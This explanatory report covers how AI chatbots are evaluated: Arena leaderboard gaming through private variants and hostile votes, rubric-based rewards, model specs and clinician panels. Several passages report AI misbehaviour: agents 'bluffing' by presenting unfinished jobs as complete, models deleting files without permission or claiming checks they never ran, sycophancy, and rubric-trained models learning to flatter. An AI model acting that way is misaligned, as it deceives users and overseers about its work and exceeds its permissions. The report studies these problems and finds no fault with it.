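Arena also uses the votes to route prompts. In February 2026 it launched Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model expected to answer it best. Arena says the routing draws on more than five million votes.

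### Llama 4 Maverick

The version of Maverick that Meta entered on Arena had "Experimental" in its name. Press reports at the time said it ranked second. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it to the site.

In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles so people could inspect the answers, and said it was updating its policies.

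Both versions were Maverick models, so the gap of about 30 places between them shows roughly how much customizing a model for votes can raise its rank. Some of the experimental version's advantage came from style, since it also fell when LMArena's researchers controlled for length, formatting and tone.

Arena's policy, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. It does the same if the model isn't publicly available within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules prohibit what Meta did, but they still allow a company to test 20 versions and release the one that voters liked best.

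### Why the best of many scores is too high

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that testing many versions distorts the ranking even when every developer follows the rules. If a company enters two copies of the same model, each has an even chance of scoring above its true level, because the score depends partly on which visitors rate it. The chance that at least one copy scores too high is 75%. With ten copies it is 99.9%, so a company that publishes only the highest score will almost always overstate the model's level.

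The average size of the overestimate is

excess = e × s

where s is the standard error of one score and e is how far the highest of several random draws typically lies above the mean, measured in standard errors. For two copies e is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, and for 27 it is 2.00. On Arena's scale, a model that faces evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes.

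| Identical copies tested | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Ties carry less randomness than wins and losses, so with the usual number of ties these figures would be about 15% lower.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the scores don't show any difference in performance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four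 places by chance.

The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one.

The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation, and they are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that such estimates depend on the researchers' own assumption about how much the variants would differ. The objection is sound, because by the formula above, 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, while 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27.

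Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If Arena means 3,000 votes for each variant, its estimate is close to the 14 points in the table, or 12 with ties, so it looks credible for variants of equal quality.

The effect of early luck on a score shrinks as new votes come in. If a model starts with 1,000 votes that put it 22 points too high and then collects 9,000 more, about 2 of those points remain. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. With 2,000 new votes, the model in this example would still be about 7 points too high. Leading models can be less than 7 points apart, so the error could still change their order. Companies also announce their rank when they launch a model, before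 most of the new votes arrive.

But if voters really do prefer one version of Aya-Vision, its score will stay higher however many new votes come in. Arena sees this as a strength, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument works as long as the version that wins votes is also better for the people who will use it. This isn't a safe assumption for medical questions, where lay readers rated doubtful AI answers about as highly as doctors' replies.

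### The dispute over private tests and data

Singh and colleagues audited two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before Llama 4 launched, plus 16 more on the site's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found ten from Google and none from university labs.

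Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this. Arena also had an interest in the outcome, as the owner of the site. Their main disagreements were these:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for private tests | An unstated policy let selected companies test many variants | The rules had been public since March 2024 |
| Access to the tests | Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 |
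| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on Arena data | A relative gain of up to 112% on a related test | The test used an LLM judge and no human votes |

Each side was partly right about the rules. The policy passage that Willison (2024) quoted that April already allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, so the practice was not secret. But the passage doesn't mention testing many variants at once, and Arena promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow every developer to do so. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes that statement.

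The two figures for open models differ because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, which anyone can download but whose developers may keep the training data or code private. Open-weight models received another 29.7% of the data, bringing the total for both groups to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Neither side disputes that the data is unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, together about as much as 124 open models. Some OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often and said it does this to give visitors a better experience.

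A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena visitors send to it, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. Private tests widen this gap. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Arena favored large companies. Large companies build more models, so they have more to test. Cohere's nine tests were also two to three times as many as Arena reports for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test several variants. To check, outsiders would need a record of who asked for tests and whom Arena turned down.

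### Training on what Arena's visitors ask

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of Arena data by training versions of one model on the same total amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with an LLM judge instead of voters. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, a relative gain of 112%. The extra Arena data helped little on other kinds of tests.

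Arena is right that this doesn't show a model gaining 112% on the live site, because LLM judges' preferences differ from people's. Arena reported in September 2026 that they pick their own answers 70% more often than people do. But the contrast between the tests matters more than the size of the gain. If Arena's data had made the model better in general, the model should have improved on the other tests too. The model seems mostly to have learned to handle the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write.

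Arena has since run the missing test on live voters, though with images instead of text. In October 2026 its researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, on five million Arena votes and rewards based on explicit rubrics. The model rose to second place on Arena's live ranking for image generation. The rubrics may account for part of the gain, but the result leaves little doubt that a developer with enough votes can use them to train a model to rank higher.

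A company can also raise its model's rank by training it to build software that works better, rather than by copying voters' taste. In November 2026 Arena described a reward model that judges an application by having an AI agent click through it and try it out. Training with this reward raised a model's score by 50 Arena points, although the reward came only from the agent's interactions.

### Careless and hostile votes

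Everything so far assumes that voters choose the answer they prefer. Zhao and colleagues tested how the ranking changes when some vote at random. They took a public set of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and treated the ranking it produced as correct. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7B stayed 21st.

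Random votes mainly shrink the gaps between models. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of honest votes. If a tenth of all votes are coin flips, it wins about 62.6%, as if its lead were 90 points, and the expected order of the models stays the same. The jumps of five places are therefore probably due to the small number of votes, which averaged about 1,700 battles per model. Arena's text ranking of November 2026 used about 43,000 per model, so careless voters should change the ranks of established models much less.

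Hostile votes bias a model's score, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias if the same share is hostile. If a model would win half its battles on honest votes, but a tenth of its votes come from people trying to promote it, it wins 55% and gains 35 points. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 10% hostile votes raised each of the three models by at least four places. New models are the easiest to promote because their early scores depend on the fewest votes.

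Arena filters out bots, limits how many votes one internet address can cast in a day, and looks for unusual voting patterns. In October 2024 the researchers still got automated votes past these defenses, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Their study shows that manipulation was possible at the time, but gives no evidence that any company tried it.

Bad voters are hard to identify by how often they disagree with others, because conscientious voters disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and judged qualities such as reasoning and organization separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on the kappa scale, at best modestly above chance. The researchers suggest asking voters for a short reason,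 which would discourage careless clicking and make it easier to spot.

### What the voters ask about

Honest, attentive voters can still produce a misleading ranking if their questions differ from other people's. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 400 topics. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a puzzle people use to trip up chatbots. Models answered the greetings almost identically, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

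A developer can use this mixture to work out which improvements will raise a model's overall win rate most. If the model's win rate rises by 10 percentage points on programming and AI, its overall win rate rises by 3 points. The same improvement on a subject that makes up 1% of prompts adds only 0.1 points, even if the subject is as important as drug safety.

Jung and colleagues also ranked the models within 53 broader categories by the share of decided votes each model won. Most category rankings resembled the overall one, but in data processing and analysis the correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company that chose a model for data work by its overall rank would have missed some of the best candidates. Similarly, MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall but first in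 mathematics.

Math problems can also show whether voters reward correct answers. Jung and colleagues had two language models grade pairs of answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the graders agreed. In 23% of these pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The remaining 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, and both graders could have made the same mistake in some cases. Voters tended to choose the wrong answer on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as taxes and discounts.

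Both answers were correct in 67% of the pairs, and voters still picked a winner in more than half of those. That can be reasonable, since one explanation may be clearer than the other. So once a company's model gets the mathematics right, the easiest way to win more votes is to improve how it explains the answer.

### A referee that the players pay

Arena began as a university project and is now a large business that earns money from the developers it ranks. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January. On October 8 Arena announced another $200 million in investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

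Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a market-research profile, reports that developers pay for evaluations by the number of battles, while voters get free use of the models instead of pay. The profile contrasts this with Mercor, which charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers. The price difference gives developers a reason to rely on the crowd even for questions that experts would judge better.

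Taking payment from customers gives Arena a conflict of interest, because it could lose revenue if a ranking angers a large one. None of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a better score. Outsiders can check part of the calculation because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, but they can't see the private tests that customers pay for. Arena also has a commercial reason to stay honest, since developers gain nothing from advertising a rank if nobody trusts the leaderboard.

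### Scores that don't depend on votes

In 2026 Arena added measures other than which answer people liked. In June it opened a leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes, for agents that carry out tasks such as writing software or researching a subject. In July it launched one that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by votes.

Arena assigns a model to each agent session at random and records how the session goes. It then estimates how much better or worse the outcomes are with a given model than with an average one, much as in an A/B test. The first version of the leaderboard averaged five signals:

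- whether the user finally marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Polished writing affects these signals less than it affects a vote between two answers, and it doesn't affect the last two at all. The others still depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the whole job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice the gap may well mark the task as a success.

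The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026, compares how well 27 models act as people intended across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never run.

Models now rank quite differently on different measures. On November 22, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth in user votes for overall text, but led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for agents by 107 points. A developer can tune a model to these newer scores too, and some ways of doing so, such as training it to ask before deleting a file, would help users.

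### How much the ranking decides

There is strong evidence that companies test models on Arena, pay for it and advertise the results. There is much less evidence that Arena's votes determine which version of a model the public gets.

Most people who describe that influence have a stake in it. An investor from Lightspeed, quoted by LMArena, called the site's data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". Singh and colleagues, several of whom build models at Cohere, write that developers usually finish with several good candidates and that a clear lead on a site like Arena can tip the choice. They know how such decisions work, but they don't name a release that was decided by votes.

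Singh and colleagues also see evidence of parallel testing in the timing of changes at the top of the leaderboard. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained the lead on the 21st. A company can't develop a new model in a week, so Google probably had several versions ready, though it could have chosen which to release on grounds other than leaderboard tests.

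Maverick is the clearest case of tuning a model for votes, but it is weak evidence that votes shape products, because Meta put the version voters preferred on the leaderboard and gave developers a different one to download. OpenAI employees, however, described how the company released a version of GPT-4o that users preferred despite testers' objections. No comparable account from inside a company shows Arena's voters deciding a release.

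Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the score of every private variant and limit each developer to testing about three at a time. Arena still publishes results only for models that become public. If it published the rest, outsiders could count how often companies ship the version voters ranked highest. A company that tested ten versions and chose one at random would ship the top-ranked version one time in ten. A much higher rate would suggest that votes influence the choice, although the voters' favorite may also be the version that did best on the company's own tests.

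## How do companies build expert judgment in, and where does it fail?

Companies write rules for how a model should behave, train it on specialists' criteria, and ask clinicians to review its handling of sensitive conversations. Any of these can outweigh users' ratings. But company staff write the general rules and choose the specialists, and the specialists often disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers about mental health, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Models can also learn to satisfy a written criterion without giving better advice.

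### Rules written by company staff

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and its in-house testers check new models against it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. The public has a smaller role. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a pilot in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules.

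Each rule has a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the strictest rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. They can override the default of being truthful and objective, but only with an explicit instruction. The model can adjust weaker defaults, such as tone and style, based on context. If someone seems anxious about a business plan, the model may use gentler words, but it should still mention a serious flaw.

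A thumbs-up has no authority in this system because it isn't an instruction. It can still change the model's behavior if OpenAI trains on it, as happened in April 2025 despite the company's written rule against sycophancy.

OpenAI wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. It also says it aims to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't easily check that commitment, because it concerns the company's intentions and depends on someone's judgment of which time is beneficial.

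The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganization around five values: following people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail in situations its users didn't anticipate, where they need it most. OpenAI also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

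OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted sections, such as "love humanity" and "be curious", were about more than style. He adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. With fewer written rules about style, other training signals, including users' ratings, may have more influence on a model's tone.

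Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It also counts giving deliberately vague answers to placate someone as dishonest. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, describes telling people things that are hard to hear as a way of caring for them.

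Anthropic's web page *Claude's Constitution* calls the constitution the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document, so in principle it outranks users' ratings. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialized models don't fully fit it.

Claude's constitution has two lead authors, both philosophers at Anthropic. The company also credits outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among the authors. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and they recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That would give outsiders a standard Anthropic didn't write, but human rights law won't settle questions such as how bluntly a chatbot should criticize a business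 plan.

Most of the people who write these documents are experts in model behavior, policy or ethics, not in the subjects users ask about. The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of a mistake OpenAI's models might make. Its remedies included avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify which dosages are wrong. An honesty rule will stop a model from falsely reassuring someone about ibuprofen only if the model can detect that the reassurance is false.

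### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document, can't cover every situation, and can accidentally teach a model to break a rule. OpenAI treats such an error as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behavior or the Spec. The rules can therefore change to fit the model, although OpenAI has to publish the change.

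*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures its models' compliance with its Model Spec. A grader model uses short rubrics to check answers to scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. Because the test uses only a few examples for each rule, it can show roughly where a model falls short, but not how often ChatGPT breaks a particular rule in everyday use.

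Claude still flatters some users despite a rule against it. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The classifier looked at whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It may have flagged some conversations in which the user was right and there was little to push back on.

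### How physicians' criteria become a score

Rubrics can supply the specialist knowledge that general rules lack. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and a group of 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

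The table shows how this would work for the two answers to the ibuprofen question, with invented criteria and points.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Warns of strain on the kidneys | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about an alternative | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the person's discomfort | 2 | 0 | 2 |
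| Says the two drugs do not interact | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Total | | 18 | −7 |

The score is

points earned / total of all positive points

The positive points add up to 20, so the short answer scores 90% and the long one −35%. The long answer gets credit for its sympathy but loses far more points for the false reassurance. A model's overall score is its average across all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

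A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues checked its decisions against physicians' on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of a possible 1. It agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did in five of the seven themes HealthBench covers. The grader is therefore about as reliable as one more physician, and another physician would dispute many of its decisions.

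Scores rose quickly after the benchmark appeared. In May 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. On a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, o3 scored 32%, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 46% that August.

Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored only 13%. Most doctors don't write chatbot answers as part of their job, and a rubric with ten criteria favors an answer that covers many points over one that covers only the two most important, so the low score doesn't mean they gave dangerous advice. Such a rubric also gives developers another reason to make answers longer, even though nobody is voting on them.

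### Training on rubrics

A company can use the same calculation as a training reward. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, an LLM judge scores each one against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric score replaces the reward model's prediction of what people would like. If the chatbot starts behaving strangely, developers can check which criteria it was earning points for, which they can't do with a single predicted rating.

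Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They had a language model write a checklist for each instruction, then used the checklist scores to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Of the methods they tested, including training with existing reward models, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains were modest, such as a 3-point rise in win rate on the ArenaHard test.

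In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues compared rubrics with a simpler reward, an LLM judge's overall rating of each answer. Relative to training on overall ratings, training on rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers. HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that score well on rubrics.

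In both experiments, language models wrote most or all of the rubrics used in training. The results suggest that a list of criteria makes a better reward than an overall judgment, but they provide little evidence about whether experts write better criteria than anyone else. To test that, researchers could train copies of the same model on rubrics from pharmacists, ordinary users or a language model, then have other pharmacists check each copy's answers for errors.

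Training can also exploit weaknesses in a rubric. Suppose the judge gives the 2 points for acknowledging discomfort to any answer that contains "I'm sorry to hear that". Those points add only 0.1 to the reward, but training can amplify a small advantage, as it does with length. The chatbot could start saying this to nearly everyone, which would raise its score without improving its medical advice.

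Huang and colleagues saw something similar in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). In early training runs, their model learned to open its answers by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer. They added a rubric that penalized these habits. Rubrics can therefore produce flattery even without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that rubric criteria emphasizing empathy and supportiveness could make a model agree too readily.

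A rubric with good criteria can still miss an error. An answer that earns all 20 points in the ibuprofen example but also recommends a dangerous dose of another painkiller still scores 100%, because no criterion mentions that drug. Companies can reduce this risk by adding a general criterion for factual accuracy, but then the grader has to know the facts without the physician's help.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

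In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says that clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists helped with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. They wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, rated the safety of different models' answers, and advised the company on its approach. Their judgment therefore influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's evaluation of it.

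Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, comparing the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Reduction in undesirable answers |
|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% |

These reductions are smaller than the 65% to 80% that OpenAI reported for the same update. The larger figures are estimates for ChatGPT's traffic, while the clinicians judged conversations chosen for their difficulty. Neither set shows how common bad answers still are, since a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad answers in 100 to about 19, or from 4 to about 2.

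The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. One way to interpret this is to assume that every answer has a correct label, desirable or undesirable, and that each clinician independently finds it with probability a. Two clinicians then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Under these assumptions, agreement of 71% corresponds to an individual accuracy of about 82%, and agreement of 77% to about 87%. A single clinician would then mislabel roughly one answer in six, and a majority vote among three would mislabel about one in 14.

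A majority vote among clinicians helps only if they disagree because some of them have made mistakes. Some clinicians may believe that a chatbot should urge a distressed person to call a crisis line at once, while others would first ask what has happened. A larger panel would show which view is more common, but not which helps people more. To find that out, OpenAI would need to know how people fared after the conversation.

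These clinicians still agreed more often than the experts in MultiPref, who disagreed on half of their comparisons. The two studies asked different questions, and judging whether an answer is acceptable may be easier than choosing between two acceptable ones. Raters also agree more often by chance when most answers get the same label. If 80% of the answers were desirable, two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI's agreement figures would be more informative if the company also reported how often clinicians called an answer desirable.

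### Can a model learn an expert's judgment?

An expert can't review every answer, so companies need models that can predict what the expert would say. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can do this when there is no answer key. Three language technology researchers and six people from the IT industry had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Lin's team then tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to give each expert's exact scores on 438 proposals it hadn't seen.

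They tried four methods: giving the model only a description of the task, adding a few scored examples to that description, fine-tuning the model on each expert's scores, and model editing, which uses a small number of examples to make targeted changes inside the model. The averages below weight the nine experts equally.

| Method | Average match | Worst-matched expert | Best-matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
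| Description only | 16% | 2% | 34% |
| A few examples | 27% | 11% | 44% |
| Fine-tuning | 33% | 22% | 46% |
| Model editing | 29% | 20% | 39% |

The model matched some experts much better than others. Before any training, it gave expert A's exact score 34% of the time but expert C's only 2%. A company that chose its experts partly by how well its model could imitate them would end up with people whose judgment was already close to the model's.

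Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their backgrounds, explain their criteria and give reasons for some scores. Adding the criteria to the background information used in model editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. Adding both the criteria and the reasons also lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, compared with using background information alone. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their explanations after scoring and so may have been justifying their decisions in hindsight.

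If that is right, it is a problem for rubrics, which depend on experts being able to state their standards. But the experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because it tested the written criteria only through model editing, a technique developed mainly for changing individual facts. The obvious comparison would be to put an expert's criteria in the prompt of a strong current model and ask it to apply them, much as HealthBench does with GPT-4.1.

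Some of the model's errors also seem to come from using the rating scale differently from the experts. Across the model-editing tests, its innovativeness scores matched the experts' only 4% of the time, while random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time. The model must have consistently given scores that the experts rarely gave, perhaps because its scores were too high.

Lin and colleagues conclude that qualities a reader can judge from the proposal itself are easier to learn than those that require outside knowledge. Technical validity fits that pattern, with an average match of 36%. Market size does not fit it well, because the model matched the experts on it 34% of the time even though the researchers list it among the qualities that often require outside knowledge.

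About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, but all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there could have been as few as eight.

If the figure is roughly right, a model that gives an expert's exact score 33% of the time is nearly as consistent with the expert as the expert is with themselves. But when the experts changed their minds, they moved by only one point, whereas the edited model was off by two or more points 42% of the time. The experts' inconsistency can therefore explain many of the model's near misses, but not its large errors.

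The model's accuracy also depended on which examples it learned from. A single example raised its average accuracy from 16% to 22%, and accuracy peaked at 25% after six examples. Ten examples, each tested alone, produced gains ranging from 2.5 to 8 percentage points. A company with little expert time might therefore gain more by choosing informative examples than by collecting as many labels as possible.

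### Limits of expert panels

Experts cost far more than users, who rate answers for free. Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for specialists. If each comparison took an hour, as the freelance engineers' did, 10,000 comparisons would cost between $600,000 and $2 million. A leading AI company can afford that for one subject, but repeating it for every subject and language, and again whenever medical guidance changes, would be much harder.

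Expert review covers a narrow range of conversations. HealthBench's set of 5,000 is large by research standards but a tiny sample of what people ask about their health. Panels also tend to examine problems their organizers already know about. Meta learned from live conversations, not from a panel, that its chatbot was replying in English to people writing in Hindi.

The company also controls most of the process. For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited the physicians, designed the scoring, supplied the grader and built many of the models it tested. A company can shape the results just by choosing which specialties to include and which questions to ask. None of this shows that HealthBench's results are biased, and OpenAI published the conversations and criteria so that others could examine them. Outside panels provide a further check. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested the parental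 alerts that OpenAI's scores for teenage users didn't cover.

For some subjects, it isn't clear who the experts are. A company can verify a pharmacist's license, but there is no equivalent for advice about friendship or faith. Claude's sycophancy rate was highest in conversations about spirituality, where clergy from one religion might consider an answer frank and clergy from another might consider it disrespectful. Anthropic could recruit both groups, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

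## Should users or experts decide?

Users have the better claim to decide what they want from an answer, and experts have the better claim to decide whether it is true or safe. Most answers raise both questions, so someone has to separate them, and for now the AI company usually does. A chatbot trained on users' votes follows the majority even when the person using it wants something else, so counting votes doesn't let each user decide.

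### The case for users

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's assistant as a tool for empowering people. OpenAI aims to give them as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and it makes as many rules as possible easy to override because it wants to avoid overruling people's choices for their own good.

Users know what an answer is for. Someone who asks for a two-line summary of a contract may be about to sign it, or may only want to know which folder it belongs in, and a panel of lawyers can't tell which. Users also live with the result, as when a speaker has to read aloud a wedding speech that a chatbot rewrote in a style they hate.

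The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) summarizes the philosopher David Estlund's argument about government. He accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone they ruled could rightly object. The argument applies only partly to chatbots, because people can switch chatbots far more easily than governments, and a company can verify some kinds of expertise, though not in subjects such as friendship or faith.

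These reasons support letting each person choose for themselves much more strongly than they support training a chatbot on votes. If 60% of voters like long answers and the company trains on the votes, the other 40% get longer answers than they want. A setting for answer length would respect their autonomy better than training on any number of votes.

### The case for experts

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of the reply. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, for example, lay readers were poor judges of medical advice.

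Some harms appear only after the user has given a rating. According to *RLHS* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise people on decisions, companies train these chatbots on users' immediate satisfaction and ignore whether the decisions turn out well. A chatbot can then raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. For example, a shopping assistant might wrongly say that a laptop can run a certain game, and the user might rate that advice highly before the laptop arrives and they discover the error.

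Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. A campaign worker may like a message written to sway one voter, but millions of such messages could distort an election. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey about the company's rules, acknowledges that people who judge one answer at a time may not consider effects on that scale. It concludes that the company needs more deliberation and expert input before making major changes.

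Experts' authority has limits too. A pharmacist can explain how much ibuprofen raises the risk of kidney damage, but not how much pain a person should put up with to avoid that risk.

### When a large crowd gets it right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, the chance that most of 101 voters are right is

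P(majority is right) = Σ C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figures are 99.9% and less than 0.1%.

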